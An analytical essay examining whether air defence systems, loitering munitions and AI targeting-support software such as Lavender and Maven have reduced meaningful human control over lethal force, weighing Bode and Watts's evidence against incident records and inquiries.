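This sequence is the best evidence from air defence that practice can change what an armed force considers proper. The Army first had a written instruction against using the automatic mode, then made an exception for a threat that left no time, and then treated the exception as a normal way to operate. It also used a mode designed for nuclear war in a setting with very different risks. However, an expert warned about the change in advance, and officers chose to ignore him.

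### Why five aircraft were shot down

Bode and Watts also study five cases in which air defence crews shot down the wrong aircraft. The crews differed a good deal in how much time they had and what they were asked to decide.

| Aircraft | Weapon | Reported time to decide | What led to the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on USS *Vincennes* | About four minutes | The captain decided to fire |
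| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot | About one minute | The crew engaged what the system had classified as a missile |
| US Navy F-18, April 2003 | Patriot | Not reported | The system fired once a launcher was ready |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | About ten seconds | An operator fired after failing to reach his superiors, according to Iran |

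None of these weapons is a close-in system like Phalanx, so the weapons with six-second response times are mostly not the ones involved in the disasters. Only the Tor crew is known to have had just a few seconds.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner Iran Air 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed and that combat stress had probably contributed to the shootdown. This and later inquiries identified human error as the primary cause, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

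The display did make the error easier to make. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and anyone who looked up the old number could have found an aircraft that really was descending. The screen also did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued for a rate indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited space on the display and the risk of overloading the crew with information.

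Command decisions also mattered. The year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, whose captain had decided not to fire at the approaching aircraft. The navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the USS *Sides*, received the same radar data as the *Vincennes*, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This suggests that the information was good enough for a correct decision, although the ships differed in more than their software.

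The main cause was therefore human error under stress and permissive orders, though a poor display contributed. This case supports Bode and Watts's point about complexity, but not the claim that automation had reduced people to a veto. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so people kept that task and got it wrong by disregarding accurate data. It would have been a serious mistake to teach Patriot crews the obvious lesson from this case, which is to trust the computer more.

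In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, and the battery's crew fired. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The British Board of Inquiry listed several factors, including the classification criteria, the firing doctrine, the crew's training, the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

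Automation and training were both to blame. The Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified objects, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was puzzled that nobody had fixed identification problems already seen in exercises. The crew had a minute, which is a long time in close-in defence, but they didn't know enough to use it well.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference caused the display to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile, found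 an American F-18 fighter and destroyed it.

The two Patriot shootdowns killed three aircrew in total. Of the five cases, the F-18 shootdown best supports Bode and Watts's argument, because the system fired when the responsible officer had not meant it to. He was formally in the loop, but he did not understand, or had forgotten, what his order would do.

An investigation led by the Dutch Safety Board established that a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Investigators also found that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement. A complete Buk battery includes separate radar and command vehicles, but this launcher seems to have operated alone. Its crew would have had no connection to civil air traffic data, and experts think they probably mistook the airliner for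 a Ukrainian military transport.

The main cause was most likely a failure of command, since somebody sent a launcher without its usual support into an area that airliners still crossed. Nobody has established publicly which mode the launcher was in or how well its crew was trained. This uncertainty, which Bode and Watts acknowledge, makes the case weak evidence for any claim about automation.

Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people, hours after attacking bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian forces were expecting retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh said within days that an operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, had been unable to reach his superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation investigators later attributed the error partly to the crew's failure to realign the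 radar after moving the launcher.

Iran attributed the shootdown mainly to human error and broken communications, and said the short time available made both worse. Automation may have played little part in the classification, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the Tor's software would probably not have confused them. This suggests that the crew was operating the system manually. The case still supports the narrower argument that nobody can exercise much judgement in ten seconds.

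Ding traces both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software, an explanation that does not depend on norms. Officials fix the requirements early, contractors build to them, and the people who will use the system see it when it is too late to change much. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. The gap between engineers and users was enough to cause this failure, whether or not anyone thought that less human control was proper.

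Bode studies design among other practices, so her account overlaps with Ding's, but the two imply different remedies. If Ding is right, a navy could prevent many accidents by letting experienced operators help design the displays, without changing the division of labour between people and machines.

### What armed forces changed

The US Navy treated the *Vincennes* incident as more than one crew's mistake. It funded seven years of research, including studies of how people work with machines, and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

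The response to the Patriot shootdowns was more drastic. After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews then needed an Air Force controller's permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thought the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

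Bode and Watts mention this decision only in a footnote, but it is the best evidence against the view that the military simply accepted reduced human control. The United States gave up much of the weapon's usefulness against fast missiles so that a person would authorise each shot. The decision also complicates the idea that the operator's role shrank. The crew at the console lost authority, but human control over the weapon as a whole increased because someone with a wider view of the air battle now had to agree to each shot.

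The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews how to query a classification. Its board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. The British inquiry into the Tornado had likewise examined the doctrine and the software criteria as well as the crew. Both inquiries count against the prediction that investigators would ask whether operators had followed the procedure but seldom whether the procedure was sound. However, Ding finds that boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process, because military operators usually staff them and do not want to implicate senior procurement officials.

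The corrections were limited. According to Hawley, the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Researchers recommended a new approach to training, but the Army mostly added material to the old courses.

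The American armed forces responded to what had happened by correcting the displays and the authority to fire, which they could do by order. They did much less to give operators the years of practice they need. The American record doesn't show whether Russia or Iran did anything comparable.

### From a smaller role to an acceptable one

Bode and Watts argue that the problems of supervising automated weapons were well known, that states kept automating air defence anyway, and that states have therefore "implicitly accepted" a compromised human role. The first two claims are well supported, but the third needs further evidence, because people continue with arrangements they dislike when they see no alternative. A ship's captain may think six seconds is far too little time to supervise an automatic gun and still prefer using it to being hit by a missile.

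Officers may also accept less control because they are mistaken about how reliable a machine is. The Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode partly because it overestimated how well the system worked. An officer who thinks a machine is almost never wrong may not believe he is giving up any control worth having. Learning the error rate might change his mind, but it would not be enough if he had adopted a lower standard of control.

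The way armed forces assign blame also implies that they still expect the person at the console to exercise real judgement. The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch, although Hawley thought he had done what the Army had trained him to do. Iranian leaders blamed one of their own members. It would be odd to punish or blame someone for minimal supervision if armed forces had come to regard it as sufficient.

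Bode and Watts interpret the same reactions differently. They think blaming individuals protects the technology from scrutiny and makes operators at the bottom of the chain of command answer for design failures. Both readings may be right. An armed force can demand full judgement from its operators while denying them the time and training to exercise it. In that case, the force has kept a high official standard of human control but designed the job to a lower one.

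American law gives some support to this view. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before missile defence systems use lethal force, but nobody has defined what that means. Hawley reports that officials and developers confidently consider such requirements met even if the human contribution is little more than "a warm body" at the console. Practice has filled in the meaning of a written rule, much as the practice-based account expects, and Hawley's account suggests that insiders regard the result as adequate.

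British evidence is more ambiguous. Lord Astor said in a 2014 parliamentary answer that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations, including by Phalanx, which can find its own targets. But Phalanx also has an automatic mode. He may have meant that British crews did not use this mode, or that switching it on counted as authorisation. His answer does not make clear which he meant, and only the second would be evidence of a lower standard.

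The evidence for acceptance is therefore strongest for one army and one weapon between 1991 and 2003. Bode and Watts attribute the norm to a group of states, but for most of those states the catalogue shows little more than which systems they own. Drone Wars UK, which co-published their study, says in its summary, *Meaning-less human control*, that automation has made human control increasingly meaningless "under some conditions".

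### Is air defence a special case?

A defender of these weapons can accept most of this and still deny that it matters for other weapons. Air defence protects people already under attack. It usually fires at missiles and shells, briefly and within limits its crew has set. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave similar reasons for concluding that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control".

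Bode and Watts reply that such limits often fail in practice. Aegis's long-range radar should have given the *Vincennes* time to identify aircraft, but the ship was sailing close to an airport. The Buk seems to have been operating without the vehicles that would have given its crew more information about the target. All five shootdowns hit aircraft with people on board, regardless of the weapons' main purpose. Bode and Watts therefore consider it decisive that the operator can understand and question a particular attack, and would require this even if other limits are in place.

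Their reply is convincing for area defence systems, which share the sky with airliners and friendly jets. It is weaker for Phalanx and Iron Dome, which have no comparable failures involving either kind of aircraft. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, still thinks a high degree of it is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. An operator who insisted on checking each missile would let some through. The people below also have a claim to protection, and without an automated defence they would be exposed to the missiles.

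Some close-in defence guns can also fire at small boats, and Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, advertises the upgraded AK-630M-2 for use against "open enemy manpower" on the shore. This does not mean that anyone uses it automatically against people, but if navies did, the argument that such weapons only fire at objects would no longer hold.

In its judgement of Phalanx, the campaign clearly and publicly accepted that limited supervision can be appropriate, even though its members had every reason to be suspicious. It also explained why, so the judgement is a poor example of a norm that developed without public discussion. Its reasons limit the approval to weapons that defend against fast incoming objects under tight restrictions. If armed forces respected that limit, a veto of a few seconds would remain an exception for air defence. The exception would not cover a weapon that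 circles for hours looking for something to attack, since its crew usually has no missile coming at them.

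## Have loitering munitions reduced human control further?

Operators of loitering munitions usually have more time than air defence crews, but they may know much less about the target when they launch. The crew of a Phalanx gun knows that something is flying at the ship, whereas a soldier launching a loitering munition may know only that there are probably tanks somewhere in a wood. Bode and Watts (2023) argue in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that this uncertainty, together with software that can recognise targets, has further reduced human control over particular attacks. They have good evidence of what manufacturers have built, but much less evidence of how soldiers use these weapons.

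### From launch to impact

Soldiers launch a loitering munition from a tube or a catapult, or it takes off vertically on propellers. It flies, usually by satellite navigation, to an area the operator has chosen and circles there while its sensors search for a target. Then it dives at the target and explodes. If it has a data link, the operator follows the flight on a laptop or tablet.

How much the operator controls the search and the dive depends on the model. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs the route and the radar frequencies to look for. When the Harpy detects a matching signal, it can home in on the radar without anyone approving the attack. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling. The crew decides to destroy any enemy radar in a certain area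 but does not choose which one the Harpy attacks.

The Harop, which the company unveiled in 2009, also has a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator chooses the area, selects a target on the video and authorises the attack, and can redirect the weapon in flight. The operator can still call off the attack if, for example, a civilian walks into view, which manufacturers call a "wave-off". A gunner cannot call back a round after firing it.

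The Dutch peace organisation PAX warns in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that users of autonomous weapons may not always know exactly where and when an attack will happen, or what might trigger it. This applies to a Harpy that attacks on its own, because the launch is the last decision a person has to make. A Harop operator is equally uncertain at launch but sees the target before deciding whether to attack it.

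### From radars to people

Since the early 2010s manufacturers have concentrated on smaller loitering munitions for infantry and special forces, partly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The American Switchblade 300 weighs about 2.5 kilograms and fits in a backpack, whereas a Harpy weighs more than 100 kilograms and needs a truck. Soldiers use the Switchblade against targets such as machine-gun and mortar positions. The Israeli company UVision markets its Hero-30 as "ideal for anti-personnel missions", and its competitor Rafael designed the Spike Firefly for fighting in towns.

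The change of target matters because a radar whose signal matches a military one is almost certainly a military object and will remain one, whereas a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. International humanitarian law then forbids attacking him. A sensor may correctly identify a soldier but fail to detect that he has put his hands up. Weapons aimed at people therefore need more human judgement than those aimed at radars.

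On paper, newer loitering munitions leave more decisions to a person. The Harpy, the first loitering munition, is still the standard example of one that can attack without human approval. Manufacturers say that most later models require approval. Their brochures describe a human role closer to level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a person chooses or approves each target, than to level 4, where a person can only intervene. If armed forces had simply carried over the standard from air defence, one would expect these weapons to allow only a few seconds for a veto.

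The reason for this is probably technical. Software can recognise a radar by its distinctive signal much more easily than it can recognise a vehicle or a person on video, so somebody had to watch the screen. The Mini Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries introduced in 2019, fits this explanation. According to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), it can reportedly attack radars by itself, but a person guides it against targets that emit no signal. If manufacturers kept people in the loop mainly because the software was not good enough, they may remove those people once the software improves.

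### What the catalogue contains

Watts and Bode describe 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. They chose weapons from the established manufacturers, from newer ones in countries such as Turkey, China and Poland, and from recent wars. These are the main counts:

| Feature | Weapons, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Mainly for attacking radars | 3 |
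| Mainly for attacking tanks and armoured vehicles | 8 |
| Mainly for attacking soldiers and unarmoured vehicles | 13 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised or described as having target or object recognition software | At least 8 |
| References to AI in targeting | 2 |

The selection shows the variety of designs well, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common a feature is among the weapons soldiers actually use. Some of the 24 never entered service, including Britain's Fire Shadow, which the Ministry of Defence cancelled at a reported loss of £95 million. Watts recounts this in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, his submission to a parliamentary inquiry. Bode and Watts also left out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine. They had too little information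 about its automation, and analysts doubt that it counts as a loitering munition, because it flies to coordinates that its crew has entered.

In 2023 Bode and Watts wrote that at least 16 states had acquired weapons in the catalogue. In 2025 Bode, citing the same catalogue, wrote that at least 15 militaries had loitering munitions in service. The analyst Dan Gettinger, whom Bode and Watts cite, estimates that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 in mid-2022.

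Bode and Watts's most important finding is that many loitering munitions seem to have a latent ability to find, select and strike targets by themselves, although their manufacturers say that a person approves each strike. Bode and Watts are inconsistent about how many weapons have this ability. They attribute it to "some" loitering munitions in one passage, to "many" in another, and in a third to the ones they examined in general. "Some" fits their catalogue best, since they found signs of recognition software in only about a third of the weapons.

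Some advertisements that seem to promise autonomous attacks describe a more limited capability. Poland's WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but the mode works on targets that have already been selected. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous but adds that it strikes targets designated by the operator. If a soldier picks out a truck and the weapon follows it round a corner, the weapon steers itself, but the soldier has still chosen the target. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, says manufacturers often mean no more than this by autonomy.

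On the other hand, the step to attacking without human approval may be small. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". A weapon that already recognises and follows objects might need only a software update to attack without approval, and nobody outside the armed force would notice the update. The manufacturer of the Australian Drone40, by contrast, promises that its weapon will never attack without human confirmation, but outsiders can't check either company's statement.

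### How much ground one launch can cover

Bode and Watts report that the anti-personnel and anti-armour weapons they examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. In 2025 Bode gave the same figures for anti-personnel weapons alone. This is probably a mistake, because six hours is the endurance of the Phoenix Ghost, an American weapon that the catalogue classes as anti-armour.

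The area a weapon can reach grows with the square of its range. A weapon with a range of 5 kilometres can reach about 79 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Manhattan. At 50 kilometres, it can reach about 7,850 square kilometres, or five times the area of Greater London. The Harpy, with a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, could in principle strike a radar anywhere in an area almost the size of England.

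These figures are upper limits, because no weapon of this kind searches its whole circle. Suppose that a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide. It then searches 50 square kilometres an hour. In 15 minutes it would search 12.5 square kilometres, about 4 percent of the circle for a weapon with a range of 10 kilometres. Even in six hours it would search only 300 square kilometres, again about 4 percent of the circle for a range of 50 kilometres. (A radar seeker can cover far more ground, since it listens for signals from a distance.)

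The operator's choice of search area matters more than the weapon's maximum range. If she confines the weapon to a three-by-three-kilometre wood for half an hour, she knows roughly where and when it may attack. But if she lets it search a whole district all afternoon, villagers may return or her own side may advance before it finds anything. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, the organisation Article 36 likewise concludes that a larger area and a longer flight make the result less predictable and so reduce control.

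This argument is strong for a weapon that attacks by itself, but much weaker for one whose operator must approve the target on video, because she learns before the attack what she did not know at launch. Bode and Watts still count the uncertainty at launch as a problem for weapons of the second kind, and compare their effects to those of inaccurate explosives that may land anywhere within a wide area. But a mortar crew often fires at people it cannot see, and it cannot stop the shell after firing. If an army replaces some of its mortars with Switchblades, and the operators have a working video link and time to look, human control over those attacks has probably increased.

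### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A disputed attack in Libya is the best-known case in which a loitering munition may have chosen its own targets. In March 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, were fighting those of General Khalifa Haftar. A year later, in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for 30 minutes.

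When journalists noticed the paragraph in May 2021, many reported it as the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied this, saying the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. A spokesperson called the panel's information speculative and unverified.

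In 2018, STM advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and its promotional video appeared to show the drone detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. A 2020 article in the defence press mentioned deep learning algorithms, and others reported facial recognition. After the panel's report, the company dropped "autonomous" from its description of the drone and stressed that the operator performs the strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language and not the technology.

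The contradiction damages STM's credibility, but it doesn't establish what happened in Libya. The panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in, or that it had killed anyone. The word "or" in the panel's paragraph also leaves open whether ordinary drones or the Kargu-2 struck the retreating soldiers. Even if the Kargu-2 attacked without a data link, it may not have chosen its own target, since STM's video also advertised that an operator could enter coordinates and let the drone fly there unaided. The phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the panel had something more autonomous in mind, but it offered no evidence in that paragraph.

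Bode wrote in 2025 that, according to the panel, Libyan forces had used the Kargu-2 to attack militias without human supervision or intervention. Her claim is firmer than the panel's wording. Her earlier report with Watts concluded more cautiously that the weapon may be technically capable of such attacks but that nobody knows whether it carried one out.

STM's reaction is more informative about norms than the attack itself. STM had used autonomy as a selling point, but stopped once people associated its product with attacks that nobody had approved. Bode and Watts infer that STM no longer thought it appropriate to call the weapon autonomous in public. So in 2021 the expectation that a person should approve each strike was strong enough to make an arms manufacturer change its marketing. This counts somewhat against the view that a lower standard had already become acceptable, though STM may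 not have changed anything else.

### What crews actually do

As with air defence, manufacturers' claims are weak evidence of what crews do. Watts and Bode state that they have neither used these weapons nor observed their testing, and cannot claim to know whether armed forces use the latent functions. It remains unclear whether anyone has used even the Harpy to attack without approval, though it can do so and China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all bought it.

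There is plenty of wartime evidence that armed forces use loitering munitions, but little about who chose the targets. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan had an estimated 230 Harops, SkyStrikers and Orbiter 1Ks. It seems to have used them first against Armenian radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. This fits the shift from targeting radars to targeting people. But the available images of destroyed equipment do not show which type of munition hit a particular target, let alone whether an operator had approved the strike.

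An operator may also approve a strike without exercising much judgement. Bode and Watts note that soldiers launch the smaller weapons close to the front, while frightened and rushed, whereas advertisements show calm people at tidy screens. WB Group says that one operator can control up to ten Warmates at once, and Ukrainian operators of the Phoenix Ghost appear to have received a week of training. These are good reasons to worry about automation bias and, as in air defence, about whether operators understand the situation. But Bode and Watts base this concern mainly on research into other automated systems, and cite no study of crews approving strikes with loitering munitions.

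The pressure to remove the operator comes mainly from jamming, which cuts the data link between the operator and the loitering munition. Air defence crews, by contrast, lose control because the missile arrives too fast. A munition that loses its link must either abort or continue alone, and an army that faces heavy jamming has an obvious reason to prefer that it continue. AeroVironment's chief executive has said that greater autonomy will make the company's weapons less vulnerable to such countermeasures.

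By early 2023 the two armies in Ukraine had used at least six types of loitering munition. Ukrainian statements about autonomy conflicted. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention", but in January 2023 the Associated Press quoted him as saying of attacks without human assessment, "We have not crossed this line yet." He may not have been talking about attacks in the first interview. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, called using loitering munitions without a person in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". His remark is better evidence of changing standards than any brochure, because a government minister was publicly defending the removal of the operator. But he was talking about the future, and both men still treated human approval as the existing rule.

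Bode's more recent work does not settle the question. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she writes that people usually approve the attacks of loitering munitions, but that these weapons "appear to have the potential" to apply force without human intervention. In her policy note of May 2025, she concludes that the emerging patterns of use illustrate the acceptance of a reduced quality of control. This conclusion is stronger, but every source she cites there on loitering munitions dates from 2023 or earlier, so the note adds no new evidence of use. It cannot show whether crews have since begun to let these weapons choose their targets.

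The trend in design is therefore much better established than the trend in use. Manufacturers have shifted their designs from attacking radars to attacking people and from open country to towns, and have added software that could take over more of the operator's work. Whether armed forces let it do so depends on their rules of engagement and on what crews do when the video freezes, and they publish almost nothing about either. As a partial remedy, Watts proposes publishing accounts like the one the United States once gave the Geneva experts of its C-RAM guns, which defend bases against rockets and mortar shells. That account included how the operators and the system share the work. Britain, which has ordered the Switchblade 300, could publish a similar account of it.

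## Does AI decision support reduce control when a person still gives the order?

Decision-support software cannot carry out an attack, so a person reads its output and gives the order. An armed force can therefore use the software to find thousands of targets and still say truthfully that humans decide. It is less clear how much those humans decide when the software has already selected what they look at.

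### From data to an order

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Software can help at every stage. The table simplifies the cycle, and its last column is an illustration.

| Step | What software can do | What the approving officer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
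| Collecting data | Combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other data on one map | How old each piece of data is |
| Proposing targets | Mark objects or people that resemble known targets | Why it marked this one, and how often such marks are wrong |
| Ranking | Put the proposals in order of importance | Which criteria produced the order |
| Matching weapons | Suggest a weapon and estimate its effects | Who else is nearby |
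| Checking | Compare the target with lists of protected sites, or draft a legal justification | Whether the lists are complete and up to date |

Computers have done some of this work for decades. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. It would always give the same answer for the same figures, and an officer could check that answer by hand. Nadibaidze and colleagues focus on newer software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, often in ways that are hard to trace. If such a program rates a man as a probable fighter because of hundreds of details about his phone, an officer can't check the rating by hand.

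*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* separates descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of decision support software. Descriptive software shows where the enemy's vehicles are, predictive software estimates where they will go, and prescriptive software recommends a response. The paper suggests that armed forces may find it less of a problem to rely on machines to process data than to nominate targets. That seems right, but the two tasks can overlap, because software that marks some buildings in red on a map is already partly nominating them as targets.

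Most definitions of an autonomous weapon leave out AI decision support software, because a person still has to order the attack. On Sharkey's scale it belongs at level 2 or 3, where a person chooses from a list or approves a single proposal. Nadibaidze and colleagues complain that attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence. They have a point, since an error in a targeting database can lead to many wrong strikes, while a faulty loitering munition hits one wrong target.

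Still, not everything known about air defence applies to targeting software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which uses military systems as its main example, argues that criticisms of one type of system will not always hold for another. After an example from air defence, Bode told Ruigrok that a supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds. We can't infer from this how long officers have when they plan the next day's strikes.

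### More proposals, less time

Suppose three officers in a headquarters approve strikes, and each works eight hours a day. Analysts bring them ten proposals a day, so they can spend almost two and a half hours on each. Then the headquarters acquires software that raises the number to 100, which leaves about 14 minutes for each proposal. The officers have the same authority as before, and the software does none of their tasks.

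Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, both before and after the change. With more than two hours for each proposal, the officers catch nine out of ten errors, so one mistaken strike gets through every ten days. With 14 minutes, they catch only half, so five get through every day, which is fifty times as many as before from ten times as many proposals.

These numbers are invented, and the headquarters could avoid the result by appointing 27 more officers. But armed forces often want AI because they are short of people. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites Japan and Britain as countries that struggle to recruit and see AI as a possible remedy.

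More time also helps only if the officer can inspect the evidence. She may see coordinates, an image and a label, but not the intercepted calls that produced the label or the date the building was last checked. The same paper notes that such software lacks much of the context needed to understand people's behavior. It may be unable to tell, for example, whether a man who visits three suspected fighters in a week is a fighter himself or is delivering bread.

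Bode says AI decision support creates a "shared decision-making space" between people and AI technologies. She expects speed, automation bias and action bias (a preference for doing something over doing nothing) to narrow what people decide themselves. An officer who has a queue of proposed strikes and a commander waiting for results may find it easier to approve a doubtful one than to explain refusing it.

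Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* goes further and describes agency as distributed between people and machines. This is confusing because her policy note defines human agency as the capacity to understand a context, deliberate and act in a way that ensures responsibility, and software cannot bear responsibility. It would be clearer to say that other people made part of the decision earlier, when they labelled the data and chose how certain the program had to be. Bode herself stresses that software contains such choices.

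Her evidence is thinner on decision support than on air defence. She cites three press reports and a book chapter on Ukraine to support the claim that such systems risk turning personnel into "cogs". She also treats the three best-reported cases, the American Project Maven and the systems used in Ukraine and Gaza, as representative of a global trend. They may not be, because journalists learn most about systems whose users are willing to talk. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that without privileged access it is hard to identify what the software contributed to a particular attack.

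### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's armed forces have used two AI decision support systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people as likely members of armed groups.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, gave the best-known figures for how many targets AI can help produce in a 2023 interview. He said Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI-assisted system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. If both figures are right, the rate rose about 730-fold. Israel's military has said that Gospel gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely.

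Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The military disputed their account.

| Subject | What Abraham's sources said | What the Israeli military said |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack |
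| Review time | An officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10 percent, according to a manual check of several hundred cases | The military uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one |
| Civilian deaths | In the first weeks, commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Officers assess the expected harm to civilians for each target |

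At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A 10 percent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the people listed did not belong to an armed group. This is not an estimate of deaths, since the military did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate also comes from a few hundred cases and may not hold for the rest.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They don't explain why officers who described their own work to Abraham would have been mistaken about it.

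Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, control over individual attacks may have shrunk. Suppose that a program gives every man in a city a score from 0 to 100, and that a commander lowers the score needed for an attack from 90 to 80. He may add thousands of names in an afternoon without knowing anything about any of the men. He has made a real decision and is responsible for it, but he has decided only on a threshold. If the officers who then approve each name do little more than confirm that the score is high enough, nobody has judged whether a particular man is a fighter.

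The military's denials only partly contradict Abraham's sources. The military described what its procedure requires, while the officers described what they did, and an army can require an independent examination even if its officers spend 20 seconds on it. But the sources also said that officers had no duty to look at the raw intelligence behind a name, which does contradict the official account. No public record shows which version is correct.

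If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender supports the practice-based account better than any loitering munition does. A person would still have been formally required to approve each target, but routine practice would have reduced that approval to confirming the target's sex. But the officers described this to a journalist as something the public should know about, which suggests that not all of them had come to see it as proper.

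### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the project's main product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, now also combines images, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times also reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If officers rely on that draft, the legal check is no longer independent, because it comes from the same system that proposed the strike.

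AI decision support can save armed forces a great deal of labour. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

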